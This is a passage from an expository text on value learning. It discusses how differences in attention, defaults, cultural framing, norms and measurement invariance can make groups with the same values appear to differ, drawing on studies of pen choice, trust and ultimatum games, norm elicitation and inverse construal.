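Suppose the items are phone plans, and customers would value plan A at 2, plan B at 1 and plan C at 0 if they studied them all carefully. B and C come from the same company, which prints them side by side, so B's advantage is obvious. A comes from a competitor that lays out its charges differently, so it is hard to compare with either of the others. Let $\beta$ be 2 for B against C, 0.4 for A against B and 0.2 for A against C. Customers then choose B over C 88 percent of the time, A over B 60 percent and A over C 60 percent, so in each pair the majority chooses the plan they would value more after careful study.

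A standard value learner gives each plan one score and treats the log odds of choosing one plan over another as the difference between their scores. A's lead over C must then equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The customers' log odds are 0.4 for A over C, 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so no set of scores fits all three. B's large lead over C raises B's score, while A's small lead over C holds A's score down. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The learner therefore recommends B, although A is better and most customers who compared the two chose A.

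A second group of customers values the plans exactly as the first does, but has dealt with both companies and reads both layouts with ease. Their $\beta$ is 1 for every pair, and the learner correctly ranks A first. The learner's rankings will therefore show the two groups disagreeing about which plan is best, even though they agree.

Log odds that fail to add up are a sign that something is wrong, and Xing finds signs of this in people's votes on chatbot answers. Low attention is one possible cause, but pooling the choices of people with different tastes can have the same effect, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Suppose one housemate ranks comedies above thrillers above westerns, another ranks thrillers above westerns above comedies, and a third ranks westerns above comedies above thrillers. Then two out of three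 prefer comedies to thrillers, two out of three thrillers to westerns, and two out of three westerns to comedies, which no set of scores can fit. Log odds can also add up when the scores reflect something other than values. If customers pick familiar brands out of habit, for example, the learner can absorb the habit into the brands' scores without any sign of trouble.

### The same problem in statistics

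Sociologists met the same difficulty when they compared groups with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the log odds of an outcome. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates it with the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. The coefficient for each published article was 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women, so an article seemed to help a man's chances of promotion about twice as much as a woman's.

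Allison offers another reading, in which each scientist has a propensity for promotion and is promoted when it passes some threshold. The propensity depends on articles, years of service and other recorded factors, and also on unrecorded factors. Because the data don't record the propensity itself, each regression coefficient is the factor's true effect divided by the spread of the unrecorded factors. There was reason to think that women's careers varied more than men's in ways the data did not record. That alone would shrink every coefficient for women, even if departments valued women's and men's articles equally. Doubling the spread has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the opposite of doubling the attention multiplier.

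All the women's coefficients were closer to zero than the men's. Allison then fitted a model in which every factor had the same true effect for both sexes and only the spread of the noise differed. This model did not fit significantly worse than one with separate effects. He warns against drawing conclusions about promotions from such a reduced set of factors, but the example shows that a difference in noise can easily look like a difference in treatment.

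To estimate the difference in spread for this correction, the researcher must assume that at least one factor has the same true effect in both groups, and the data provide no foolproof way of choosing that factor. If every true effect were 40 percent smaller for women, Allison's test would attribute the whole difference to noise, however large the sample. Economists who model consumer choice sometimes make the same kind of assumption. Swait and Louviere (1993), for example, used models that let the noise differ between data sets while holding preferences equal.

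Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that most researchers need not worry about this problem. Researchers who want to know how the odds of promotion change with each published article can compare the odds directly, without assuming an underlying propensity. The problem arises only for those who want to measure that hidden quantity. Kuha and Mills looked at 84 articles with yes-or-no outcomes that cited the literature on this problem, and could make a case that a hidden quantity might be of interest in only 17 percent of them.

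Kuha and Mills are right about someone who wants to forecast sharing in the same kitchen under the same conditions. But a value learner is looking for the hidden quantity. Kuha and Mills count economists' models of choice, where the hidden quantity is a difference in utility, among the cases where the problem is real. They are also skeptical of Allison's correction, because different assumptions about what the groups share can fit the data equally well and give very different answers. They would rather measure the hidden quantity better, using several imperfect indicators of it.

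### Comparing trade-offs instead of strengths

One comparison is still useful if attention affects everything in the choice equally. For example, players in a kitchen game might be able to give the other chef different numbers of onions, losing different amounts of time by doing so. An analyst estimates how the log odds of sharing change with each onion given and each five seconds lost. The coefficients are 0.8 per onion and −0.4 per five seconds lost for the first group, and 0.4 and −0.2 for the second.

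At first sight the second group cares half as much about helping. It also seems to care half as much about its own time, and the simplest explanation is that its attention multiplier is half as large. Each coefficient is a value multiplied by $\beta$, so dividing one by the other cancels $\beta$:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.4}=\frac{0.4}{0.2}=2$$

In both groups, giving one onion is worth two five-second units, or ten seconds, of a player's own time. Economists make the same kind of comparison when they compute willingness to pay, which the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* define as the coefficient on a feature divided by the coefficient on income.

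Comparing how often the two groups share would be misleading here. When an onion takes five seconds, the first group looks more generous, sharing 60 percent of the time to the second group's 55 percent. At ten seconds, both groups share half the time. At twenty seconds, the second group looks more generous, because it shares 40 percent of the time and the first group only 31 percent.

The ratio reflects values alone only if $\beta$ is the same for helping and for cost. A hurried player may notice every second of delay but never look at the other kitchen. If the second group had the same values as the first, but gave full attention to its own time and only half to the other chef, its coefficients would be 0.4 and −0.4. The ratio would fall to 1, and the analyst would wrongly report that these players cared half as much about the other chef as the first group did.

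Defaults can also distort the ratio. If every decision is about giving exactly one onion, the analyst cannot separate the value of helping from a habit of using the bridge. A helping coefficient of 0.8 might then be 0.4 of care and 0.4 of habit. Varying the number of onions separates the two, as long as the habit doesn't change with the number.

A small cost coefficient also makes the ratio hard to estimate precisely. If the second group's cost coefficient is estimated at −0.2 but the data are consistent with anything from −0.05 to −0.35, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to about 1.1, even if the helping coefficient is known exactly.

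Even a well-measured ratio gives only relative values. If one group's ratio is 2 and another's is 1, the second group may care less about the other chef or more about its own score. The ratio is enough to predict how people will trade points for help, but applying it to a donation problem in which nobody is keeping score also requires knowing how much a point was worth to each group.

### What can break the tie

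To learn more than ratios, an investigator has to add something to the choices, and the easiest thing to add is an assumption. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume that people comparing chatbot answers all share one reward function but differ in a "rationality" scale, which serves as $\beta$ and can depend on characteristics such as age and gender. They also fix part of the scale's formula in advance to separate the scale from the reward. Without that, their model would have the same ambiguity as Xing's.

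The cooking-game study made the opposite assumption, that everyone chooses in the same way but each group has its own reward function. If one group shared 62 percent of the time and another 73 percent, its method would yield different values for the two groups, while a model like Liu and colleagues' would yield the same values but different rationality, and both would fit the data.

Either assumption can do harm if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues interpret negative values of their scale as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. Suppose most people prefer blunt answers and one community prefers tactful ones. A model that allows only one reward function could fit that community's choices with a negative scale, which would misclassify its preference for tact as poor judgment.

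An assumption is easier to defend when data could have refuted it. If two groups share all their values and differ only in overall attention, each of the second group's log odds should be the same multiple of the first group's corresponding log odds. An investigator can check this over many comparisons, and a clear violation would refute the assumption. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because groups whose values all differed by the same multiple would pass too. Records showing that both groups had the same training and time limit would support an assumption of equal attention better than simply stating it in the methods section.

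A second kind of data, such as the ratings Savani and colleagues collected before their students chose pens, can help distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. Xing finds that the time people take to choose carries information about the size of the difference between the options that the choice alone does not. In the poker example, it would help to know whether Alice was studying the cards or Bob's face.

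The investigator can also change the situation, for example by giving both groups as long as they like to decide. If the first group's sharing then rose from 62 to 73 percent while the second group's stayed at 73, hurry would be a good explanation of the original gap.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when ratings or extra time are added, because their observer already knew what people would do in every situation, including what they would say if asked. Ratings help only if people report honestly how much they like things and use the scale in a similar way. Extra time helps only if it reduces time pressure without changing what people want. But these assumptions are much more specific than "both groups choose in the same way", and an investigator can look for evidence about each one.

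### Whether people's shared assumptions reach across groups

Still, people work out what others want every day. A parent can tell a child who dislikes peas from one who is too tired to eat. Observers also tend to agree about such things, which would be surprising if nothing narrowed down the possible explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. These assumptions give them hope, because a machine with the right few might be able to learn the rest from data.

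The everyday successes show that the problem is manageable, at least among people who know each other well. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, because observers who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong answer. Parents also have much more evidence than the peas left on the plate. They know when the child last slept, they can ask the child, and they can offer peas again tomorrow.

These assumptions are less likely to hold when comparing groups. Someone can guess what a neighbor wanted by asking what she herself would have wanted if she had acted the same way. Her guess is likely to be right if they have similar habits and face similar pressures. It is less reliable if the other person grew up with different ideas about what a guest or a stranger should do, as is often true when researchers compare cultures.

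There is evidence that these assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. She attributed this to different ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in knowledge or experience. Even within one culture, people disagree about what is rational. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about which answer was reasonable, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

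If observers from two groups explain the same act differently, a value learner trained on one group's explanations will apply that group's assumptions to the other. An investigator can check for this by asking members of both groups to explain the same choices. Assumptions that both groups share are safer to use, though both groups could still be wrong. If the explanations differ, she should run the analysis under each group's assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes.

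Some assumptions probably hold across groups. For example, people in Mumbai and in California presumably both overlook more when they are rushed. The assumption that people take what they like best is less safe. When students chose pens, those in Mumbai took the one they liked best less often than those in California.

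## Finding out what each group took the situation to be

The students in Mumbai who passed over their favorite pens may have had a different idea of what a researcher's offer called for than the students in California did. An investigator can't tell this from their choices and has to find it out in other ways. People fill in the missing parts of an unclear task from what usually happens where they live, such as who tends to hear about a person's choices and whether strangers return favors. Norms about strangers and worries about reputation therefore both shape how people understand a task, so it makes sense to study them together.

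### The odd pen

In 1999 the psychologists Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus reported an experiment in which their team asked airport travelers to fill in a short questionnaire and offered them a pen as thanks. Each chose from five pens that differed only in outside color. When one pen differed from the other four, 77 percent of European Americans took it but only 31 percent of East Asians did, according to Hasegawa's *「文化」をめぐる行動随伴性 (1)*, a Japanese article on culture and behavior. When two pens were one color and three another, 71 percent of European Americans and 15 percent of East Asians took the rarer color. Kim and Markus concluded that Westerners learn to like being unique and East Asians learn to like fitting in.

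In *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008) proposed instead that the East Asians had avoided the only orange pen so as not to offend anyone, since taking it would leave none for the next person. They asked 55 students at Hokkaido University in Japan and 50 at the University of Michigan to imagine choosing from one odd pen and four matching ones. The first version of the scenario repeated the airport offer and mentioned nobody else. In the second, the student chose first among five people, and in the third, last. The table gives the share who said they would take the odd pen.

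| Situation | Japanese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else mentioned | 53% | 70% |
| First of five to choose | 45% | 47% |
| Last of five to choose | 71% | 72% |

In a fourth version the students were buying a pen in a shop, and they answered almost exactly as they had when choosing last.

The Americans and the Japanese differed clearly only when the scenario mentioned nobody else. When four people were waiting to choose, the Americans held back from taking the odd pen as much as the Japanese did, and once everyone else had chosen, the Japanese took it as freely as the Americans. Both groups also chose it far more often than the one time in five expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a Japanese dislike of standing out.

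Yamagishi and his colleagues explain the original gap by what each group assumed about the order of choosing when nobody told them. The Japanese students treated the plain version much as if they were choosing first, and the Americans as if they were choosing last. The researchers call this a default strategy. In the choice rule with $\beta$ and $\eta$, it would act as a default against choosing the odd pen, and would no longer apply once it was clear that nobody would mind. They argue that holding back is a sensible default in Japan because relationships there are harder to replace, so being disliked does more harm.

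The study had about fifty students in each country, so every comparison between the countries has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, as large as the original gap. It therefore cannot show that the difference fell to zero. The shift within each country is better evidence, because the same students changed their answers in the predicted direction. They all read the versions in the same order, but 53 other Japanese students, who each read only one version, also took the odd pen more readily when choosing last.

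The researchers also offered real pens to 654 Japanese students who had come for other experiments. Fewer students took the odd pen when the experimenter held out the cup of pens than when the cup stood in a private booth, but the effect was small.

In *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players*, Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011) point out two remaining doubts about the scenario results. Students who read the scenarios side by side may have thought about other people only because the contrast prompted them to. And someone choosing last may have assumed the odd pen was a popular color that the others had nearly used up. So the researchers seated two real participants in a row with three assistants who posed as participants. The first participant took a pen from a cup of five and passed the cup along. The cup was empty before it reached the second participant, and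 the experimenter produced a new one with the same mix of colors. Of the 30 Japanese students who chose first, 93 percent took one of the common pens, compared with 52 percent of the 31 who chose last. Picking at random would give 80 percent. No Americans took part, so this confirms only the Japanese half of the account.

### Whether the default is part of the culture

A cultural psychologist can accept all these numbers and still call the gap cultural, because people in Japan learn from one another to assume that somebody may mind, and pass this assumption on to their children. Hashimoto and colleagues accept much of this argument. They distinguish "cultural agents", who act on values they have absorbed, from "cultural game players", who pursue their goals while anticipating how others will react, and say everyone is both.

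Holding back may also come from consideration, which might make it a value after all. Comparing the person who chooses first with the person who chooses last does not separate consideration from worry about reputation, because the first can both annoy and deprive the others, while the last can do neither. The private booth comes closer, because it removes the onlooker, and it changed choices only a little. Other evidence favors worry about reputation. When Hashimoto and colleagues offered pens to 106 residents of Sapporo, those who took a common color scored higher on questionnaires about caution toward others and fear of being judged, but not on seeing themselves as part of a group.

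A value learner needs to predict where the behavior will show up again. A liking for common colors would also affect what a Japanese customer chose in a shop. A habit of holding back when others might mind would not, but it could affect behavior in situations that have nothing to do with pens. For example, in an experiment by Suzuki and Yamagishi that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, more than two thirds of Japanese participants said they had done worse than their school's average on an intelligence test. When a correct judgment earned a bonus, more than two thirds said they had done better.

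### One added sentence

Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides their assumptions about pens, but the anthropologist Lee Cronk changed what a task meant within a single group. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk 2007) describes fifty games that Maasai men played in north central Kenya. Each player started with 100 Kenyan shillings, about a day's wage. The first player could give any part of his money to the second, Cronk tripled the gift, and the second could return any part of what he then had. The players came from towns about 15 kilometers apart and knew only that the other player was a Maasai man from the area.

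In half of the games, the instructions included an extra sentence: "This is an osotua game." Osotua literally means umbilical cord, and it also describes a lasting bond between people who help each other in need. Partners ask only for what they need, give what they are asked for if they can, and don't keep accounts. This bond is quite different from debt, for which the Maasai have another word.

With the added sentence, first players gave 31 percent of their money instead of 38, and second players returned 25.5 percent of what they had instead of 32.5. First players also expected to get back 64 shillings instead of 90. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the sentence had made the men less trusting.

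Cronk thinks this would be a mistake, because the relation between giving and returning changed too. In the plain games, men who gave more expected more in return, as an investor would. In the osotua games that link was weak, and second players returned a larger share to men who had given less. Cronk concludes that the players had moved from investing toward responding to need.

The evidence is weak in places. The difference in first players' gifts was not statistically significant, even though Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count a difference in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. The first 25 men to arrive each day played the plain game and the next 25 played the osotua game, so early arrivals may have differed from later ones, though the two groups were similar in age and number of wives.

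There is no reason to expect Maasai men who arrived earlier in the day to have different values from those who arrived later. But if the two groups had come from different peoples, a value learner that ignored the added sentence would have reported a difference in values. Other features of an experiment also affect behavior. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin pooled 84 runs of the trust game and found that differences in how the experiments were run explained about 40 percent of the variance in trust.

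### The same game in fifteen societies

The largest early comparison of this kind used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. University students' average offer is usually 40 to 45 percent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, mostly for stakes of a day's wage or more. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga of Peru and the Quichua of Ecuador, to nearly 60 percent in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia.

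The researchers ranked the societies by how much people depended for their living on cooperating with others outside the immediate family. A second ranking combined how much people bought and sold in markets with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their politics. The field workers made most of these rankings by standing in line and swapping places until nobody needed to move, a method the researchers acknowledge is subjective. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers, and societies more involved in markets offered more. Within a society, however, people who worked for wages or grew crops for sale did not generally offer more than their neighbors.

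In some places, players seem to have recognized the game as something they already knew, though market life may have taught people to value fairness toward strangers. The Orma of Kenya played a public goods game, in which players put money into a common pot and the experimenter increases it and shares it out equally. They called it "the harambee game", after the collections Orma communities hold to build a school or a road, and gave an average of 58 percent of their stake. Wealthy Orma are supposed to give more to a harambee, and they gave more in this game too. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind the Orma of a harambee, wealth made no difference. Only 24 people played the public goods game, but the contrast is what we would expect if the Orma were following the rules of a harambee. If wealthy Orma were more generous in general, they should have given more in both games.

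Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players refused some offers of *more* than half the money. An unrequested gift there puts the receiver in debt, and the giver may call in the debt at an awkward time. The refusals make sense if players took the money to be this kind of gift, even though they look absurd in a game about money.

### Playing with nobody in particular

Several critics doubt that anonymous games show much about people who seldom deal with strangers. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner had Ju/'hoan people of the Kalahari play such games and then followed what they did with their winnings. According to a summary quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, they were stingy in the experiments and did not punish stinginess, but were generous and did punish in what she calls "games of life". The website Peaceful Societies reports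 that she concluded the Ju/'hoansi follow long-established sharing rules as long as they can all watch one another, but can be selfish when nobody can tell who did what. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, found no robust correlation between how much Tsimane' people in Bolivia gave in games and how much they shared food or contributed to a feast. Cronk also cites Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein, who criticized such studies in 2006 for paying too little attention to culture and framing.

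Anonymity may not be complete either. Pisor and colleagues report that players in a small community know the unnamed other person must be one of the few people who turned up that day.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the players could tell the game from village life. Most knew the ethnographer well enough to trust a promise of secrecy. If they had been playing to protect their reputations, they should have refused low offers to avoid becoming known for accepting them. Yet the Tsimane' accepted all 70 offers, nearly half of which were for 30 percent or less. In another game, making choices public also had little effect on how the Aché of Paraguay and the Machiguenga played.

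This is a good answer to anyone who thinks villagers cannot grasp anonymity, but it does not answer Wiessner, because the Ju/'hoansi seem to have grasped it very well. She objects that a game without onlookers leaves out the rules by which they normally share. A system trained on the game would therefore predict that they are stingy at home.

Toshio Yamagishi, a psychologist who co-authored the pen studies, questioned the link with markets. His *Preferences, beliefs, and heuristics* (2005) offers three explanations for it. People in market societies may have acquired a taste for fairness. Or they may talk about exchange so often that they recognize an abstract game as a kind of exchange, while people elsewhere, with the same taste for fairness, do not. Or the game's resemblance to exchange may trigger a habit of dealing fairly before they have thought about it. If people learned a taste for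 fairness through trading, it should be strongest in the individuals who trade most, and the data did not generally show this. A whole community shares its ways of talking, so the second explanation fits the data better, though Yamagishi favors the third.

Henrich and colleagues call his alternatives plausible, but reply that a community can also acquire a taste by imitating its successful traders, which would spread the taste to people who never trade. They add that reading the game as an exchange can be described as a preference that applies only in certain contexts. That description may be convenient for the theory, but a value learner still has to know which contexts those are before applying the preference elsewhere.

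They also concede that players in different places must have understood the game differently. Some of the field workers had even supplied an analogy, such as the Aché way of dividing an animal's fat. In a second round of research, the team used identical procedures and a standard script, which they translated into each language and back again to check it. Average offers still ranged from 25 to 51 percent, so it is unlikely that differences in procedure produced the original range. Yamagishi's second explanation could still be right, because people can hear the same script and understand the game differently.

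### Asking what the game was about

An investigator can start by piloting the task with a few people from each group and asking them to explain it in their own words. Interviews about local customs help her recognize the ones they mention. If players in one group keep calling the game by the name of a village collection, she learns that they connect the two, which their choices alone would not have shown. Pilots fail when the first volunteers are unusual, for example because they speak her language or have worked for researchers before. If she keeps rewriting the instructions until both groups behave alike, she may remove a real difference in values along with the misunderstanding, so she should judge the wording by how people describe the task, not by what they choose.

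The next step is a comprehension test, which asks players what would follow from particular moves. In the Maasai games, a player might be shown the first man giving 30 of his 100 shillings and have to work out that the second would then hold 190. Cronk used real coins on small boards for this, since many of the men could not read but all handled cash. The test checks whether players know the rules, but someone can pass it and still believe that the researcher is testing honesty, or that the other player does not exist.

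Dropping people who fail to understand the game can also distort the comparison. Henrich and colleagues report that Hadza women in Tanzania who needed fewer practice examples made higher offers in the ultimatum game. Excluding the slower learners would have made Hadza women look more generous, and it would have had less effect on a group with more schooling.

After the game, the investigator can ask what it was about and whether it resembled anything in the player's life. Open-ended questions should come first, because asking "Did you feel you were competing?" suggests the idea of a contest. The answers can also reveal motives that nobody had thought of. Some players told the anthropologist Richard Sosis in interviews that they had wanted to be compensated for their time. Henrich's team listened for the same explanation at its own sites and did not hear it.

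How researchers present the other players affects how much they learn from such interviews. Pisor and colleagues report that in Fiji, people who had divided money among photographs of fellow villagers were two to three times as likely to relate the game to their daily lives as people in neighboring communities who had played anonymous games.

People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or make up a reason for something they did without thinking. Cronk checked for the first problem by repeating his analysis without five players who had earlier given him interviews about osotua and might have guessed what he hoped to see. The differences grew. Who runs the study also matters. When Henrich had four people run a game with Mapuche farmers in Chile, the foreign anthropologist had no detectable effect, but the farmers cooperated less when a Chilean man who was not Mapuche ran it.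 An investigator comparing two groups can have members of both conduct the interviews and see whether the answers change with the interviewer.

Henrich and colleagues found that most players did not mention any real-life counterpart to the games, but noted that a resemblance might affect people without their being aware of it. A group may therefore have treated a game like a familiar situation from local life even if its members mentioned none in interviews.

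### What players expect of one another

Two groups can want the same thing and still behave differently because they expect different behavior from other people. Suppose everyone in both groups is willing to put as much into a common pot as they think the others will. If the first group expects 60 shillings from each person and the second expects 30, the first will give twice as much. Asking people how much they expect others to give would reveal this difference.

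Such expectations can last even when they are wrong. Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug cite a study in which most Japanese respondents considered their own values individualistic but believed that other Japanese held collectivistic ones. If everyone acts on that belief, their behavior will seem to confirm it.

The usual method is to ask each player what the others will do and to pay a bonus for a close guess. But people tend to assume that others are like them, so a generous player will predict generosity. And a player who has just kept everything may say that the others will too, because it makes the choice look better. Asking before the game prevents this kind of excuse but may make players think about others when they otherwise wouldn't. The investigator can ask half the players before and half after, and compare their answers. She can also ask what each player would give if the others gave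 nothing, half or everything, which shows how the player responds to others without relying on the player's guess.

The link between people's expectations and their choices can depend on what they take the game to be. For *Cooperation in Context*, Gerkey ran a public goods game in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where post-Soviet collectives coordinate fishing and herding. When he described the game in terms of these collectives, what players gave was related differently to what they expected of others.

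### Measuring a norm apart from the choice

Players may also differ in what they think others will approve of. An investigator who infers a norm from choices and then uses it to explain the same choices is reasoning in a circle. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to avoid this in 2013.

1. The investigator recruits people from each group who will not play the game.
2. They read a description of the situation and of everything a player could do in it.
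3. They rate each action on a four-step scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The aim is to give the rating that most others in their group will give, whatever they think themselves.
4. The investigator picks one action at random and pays a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matches the group's most common one.
5. She converts the ratings to numbers, from −1 through −1/3 and 1/3 to 1, and averages them.

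The bonus turns the rating into a *coordination game*, in which people do best by choosing what others choose. Since they cannot consult one another, their best guide is their shared understanding of how people ought to behave. The bonus also gives them a reason not to flatter themselves or the researcher.

Suppose ten people from each of two groups rate what a player in a kitchen game does with an onion after the other chef asks for help.

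| Rating | First group: keeping it | First group: sharing it | Second group: keeping it | Second group: sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate (−1) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhat inappropriate (−1/3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Somewhat appropriate (1/3) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Very appropriate (1) | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | −0.53 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

If keeping the onion is drawn, the bonus goes to the five people in the first group who called it very inappropriate and the four in the second group who called it somewhat appropriate. Both groups approve of sharing, but they disagree about keeping. The first group rates sharing 1.40 points more appropriate than keeping, and the second group rates it 0.53 points more appropriate.

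Suppose any player who shares loses 1 unit of reward, and each point of appropriateness is worth 1 unit to every player. The log odds of sharing are then 0.40 in the first group and −0.47 in the second, so the first group shares 60 percent of the time and the second 39 percent. A value learner that left out norms would infer that the first group cared more about the other chef, even though the players differ only in what their groups find acceptable.

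Krupka and Weber used the method to explain why people behave differently in games with the same possible outcomes. In one game, a player starts with ten dollars and can give some to the other player. In another, both players start with five dollars, and one of them can give money or take it. Raters judged it worse to take the other player's five dollars than to keep all ten, and players' choices shifted in the direction the ratings predicted.

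The ratings don't measure how much people care about following the norm. To estimate that, an investigator needs data on people's choices in several situations with different ratings. The ratings also don't show whether people endorse the norm themselves, which matters if she has to classify it as a value or a constraint.

The method can also fail if raters converge on something besides the norm, such as the answer that sounds most polite. If a group contains two communities with different norms, members of the smaller one will earn more by reporting the larger one's norm, so their own won't show up in the averages. The description may also include an interpretation that players wouldn't make themselves. Raters read that the other chef has asked for help, while a player in the middle of a round may take the same signal for part of the scenery. The investigator should describe the scene as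 a player would encounter it, and ask some raters what they think is going on before they rate anything.

### Inferring the task along with the reward

All these checks require questioning people, but a system that learns from recorded behavior may have to infer what people took the task to be from the behavior itself. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show how this could work in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use *construal* for the simplified version of a task that a person plans with, and *inverse construal* for the problem of inferring it.

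Ordinary IRL assumes that the person knows how the task works and asks which reward $R$ best explains the observed path $\zeta$. Inverse construal asks which reward and which construal $C$ best explain it together:

$$P(R,C\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,C)\times P(\zeta\mid R,C)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". For each combination of reward and construal, the observer multiplies how plausible it was before seeing the person act, $P(R,C)$, by how likely the person would be to take that path if that combination were correct, $P(\zeta\mid R,C)$. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

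In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that looks locked but isn't. If she goes to the fast-food place, she may prefer it, or she may not know she can reach the bakery.

Suppose an observer sees her choose in three neighborhoods. In the first, both places open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place. Suppose also that nine times out of ten she goes to the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach, and that the observer initially considers all four combinations equally likely.

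| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Chance of the three trips | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 81% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |

The observer should be 82 percent sure that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who assumed she knew about the buildings would consider only the first and third rows and be 90 percent sure that she prefers fast food.

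Without the trip in the first neighborhood, the observer who allows for both construals would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at about one in three. Modeling construals therefore helps most when the data include a situation in which the misunderstanding could not have affected the choice.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in small mazes, where some simulated walkers failed to notice gaps in the walls. In the case like Alice's, a learner that inferred only the reward was confidently wrong, while one that inferred both reward and construal got it right. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the case like Alice's, 70 percent identified the walker's real preference, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three easier cases. The researchers had warned participants that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the experiment shows that people can use such a possibility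 when someone points it out, but not that they would think of it themselves.

A value learner needs the same kind of hint. The researchers wrote the possible construals into their program by hand, and they acknowledge that real settings have far too many features to do this. If the right construal is missing from the list, the learner will explain the behavior with the wrong reward, as before. The mazes involved only mistakes about how a task works. Players who think a game is a contest may still understand every rule, so a learner would need a separate way to represent what they think the game is for.

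Some of the same researchers followed this in 2024 with *Concept Alignment*, which argues more broadly that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. Kim and colleagues' work on foresight addresses the related problem of inferring both how far ahead people plan and what they want. Such methods need a list of candidate construals, which could come from interviews in which each group describes the task in its own words.

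If the groups understood the task differently, the best remedy is usually to reword it and run it again. Keeping only the players who understood it the same way is quicker, but can make the comparison lopsided. If one group took the game for a charity appeal, but only the university graduates in the other group did, the investigator would be comparing a cross-section of the first group with graduates from the second. Sometimes no wording works, because people in one place see the money in any game as a gift and people in the other see it as a wage. The investigator should then report that the two groups faced different choices, and leave open which of them is more generous.

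## Checking that the same act measures the same value in each group

Groups that agree about the situation can still express the same value through different acts, or through the same act to different degrees. For example, two families may be equally fond of a grandmother. One lives in another city and phones her every Sunday. The other lives across the street, and someone visits her most evenings. A researcher who counted phone calls would wrongly conclude that the second family cared less about her, even though both families understand what a phone call to a grandmother means.

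Survey researchers faced this problem long before value learners existed, because they ask people in dozens of countries the same questions and compare the answers. These comparisons require *measurement invariance*, which means that a measure relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group.

### What an answer depends on besides the trait

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model:

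$$\text{observed score}=\nu_g+\lambda_g\,T+\varepsilon$$

$T$ is a person's level of the trait, such as how much they care about helping strangers. The *intercept*, $\nu_g$, is the expected score for someone in group $g$ whose trait level is zero. The *loading*, $\lambda_g$, is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error, $\varepsilon$, varies randomly from answer to answer and averages to zero over many people. The intercept and the loading can differ between groups.

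Suppose a survey asks people to rate how well "I go out of my way to help strangers" describes them, from 1 to 5. Two groups have the same average trait, 2, and the same loading, 1. The first group's intercept is 1, so its average answer is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.0. People in the second group think it vain to praise themselves, which lowers their intercept to 0.5 and their average answer to 2.5. The second group looks half a point less helpful even though both groups care equally about strangers.

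Differences in loadings can mislead too. If both intercepts were 1 but the second group's loading were 0.5, perhaps because the translation was vague, the averages would be 3.0 and 2.0. A school program that raised the trait by one unit in both groups would raise the answers by 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so it would seem to work half as well in the second group.

The equation has the same form as the choice rule with a default and an attention multiplier. The default corresponds to the intercept, the attention multiplier to the loading, and the difference in value to the trait. Survey researchers usually ask several questions about the same trait, which gives them an advantage over someone who watches a single kind of choice.

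### Which comparisons each level allows

Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of attitudes toward immigration in Germany and the United States. The three questions are whether immigrants should be welcome, whether they should get support when they arrive, and whether the country should encourage them to come. Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, and each level in this table includes the one above it.

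| Level | What the groups share | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same trait | Nothing yet |
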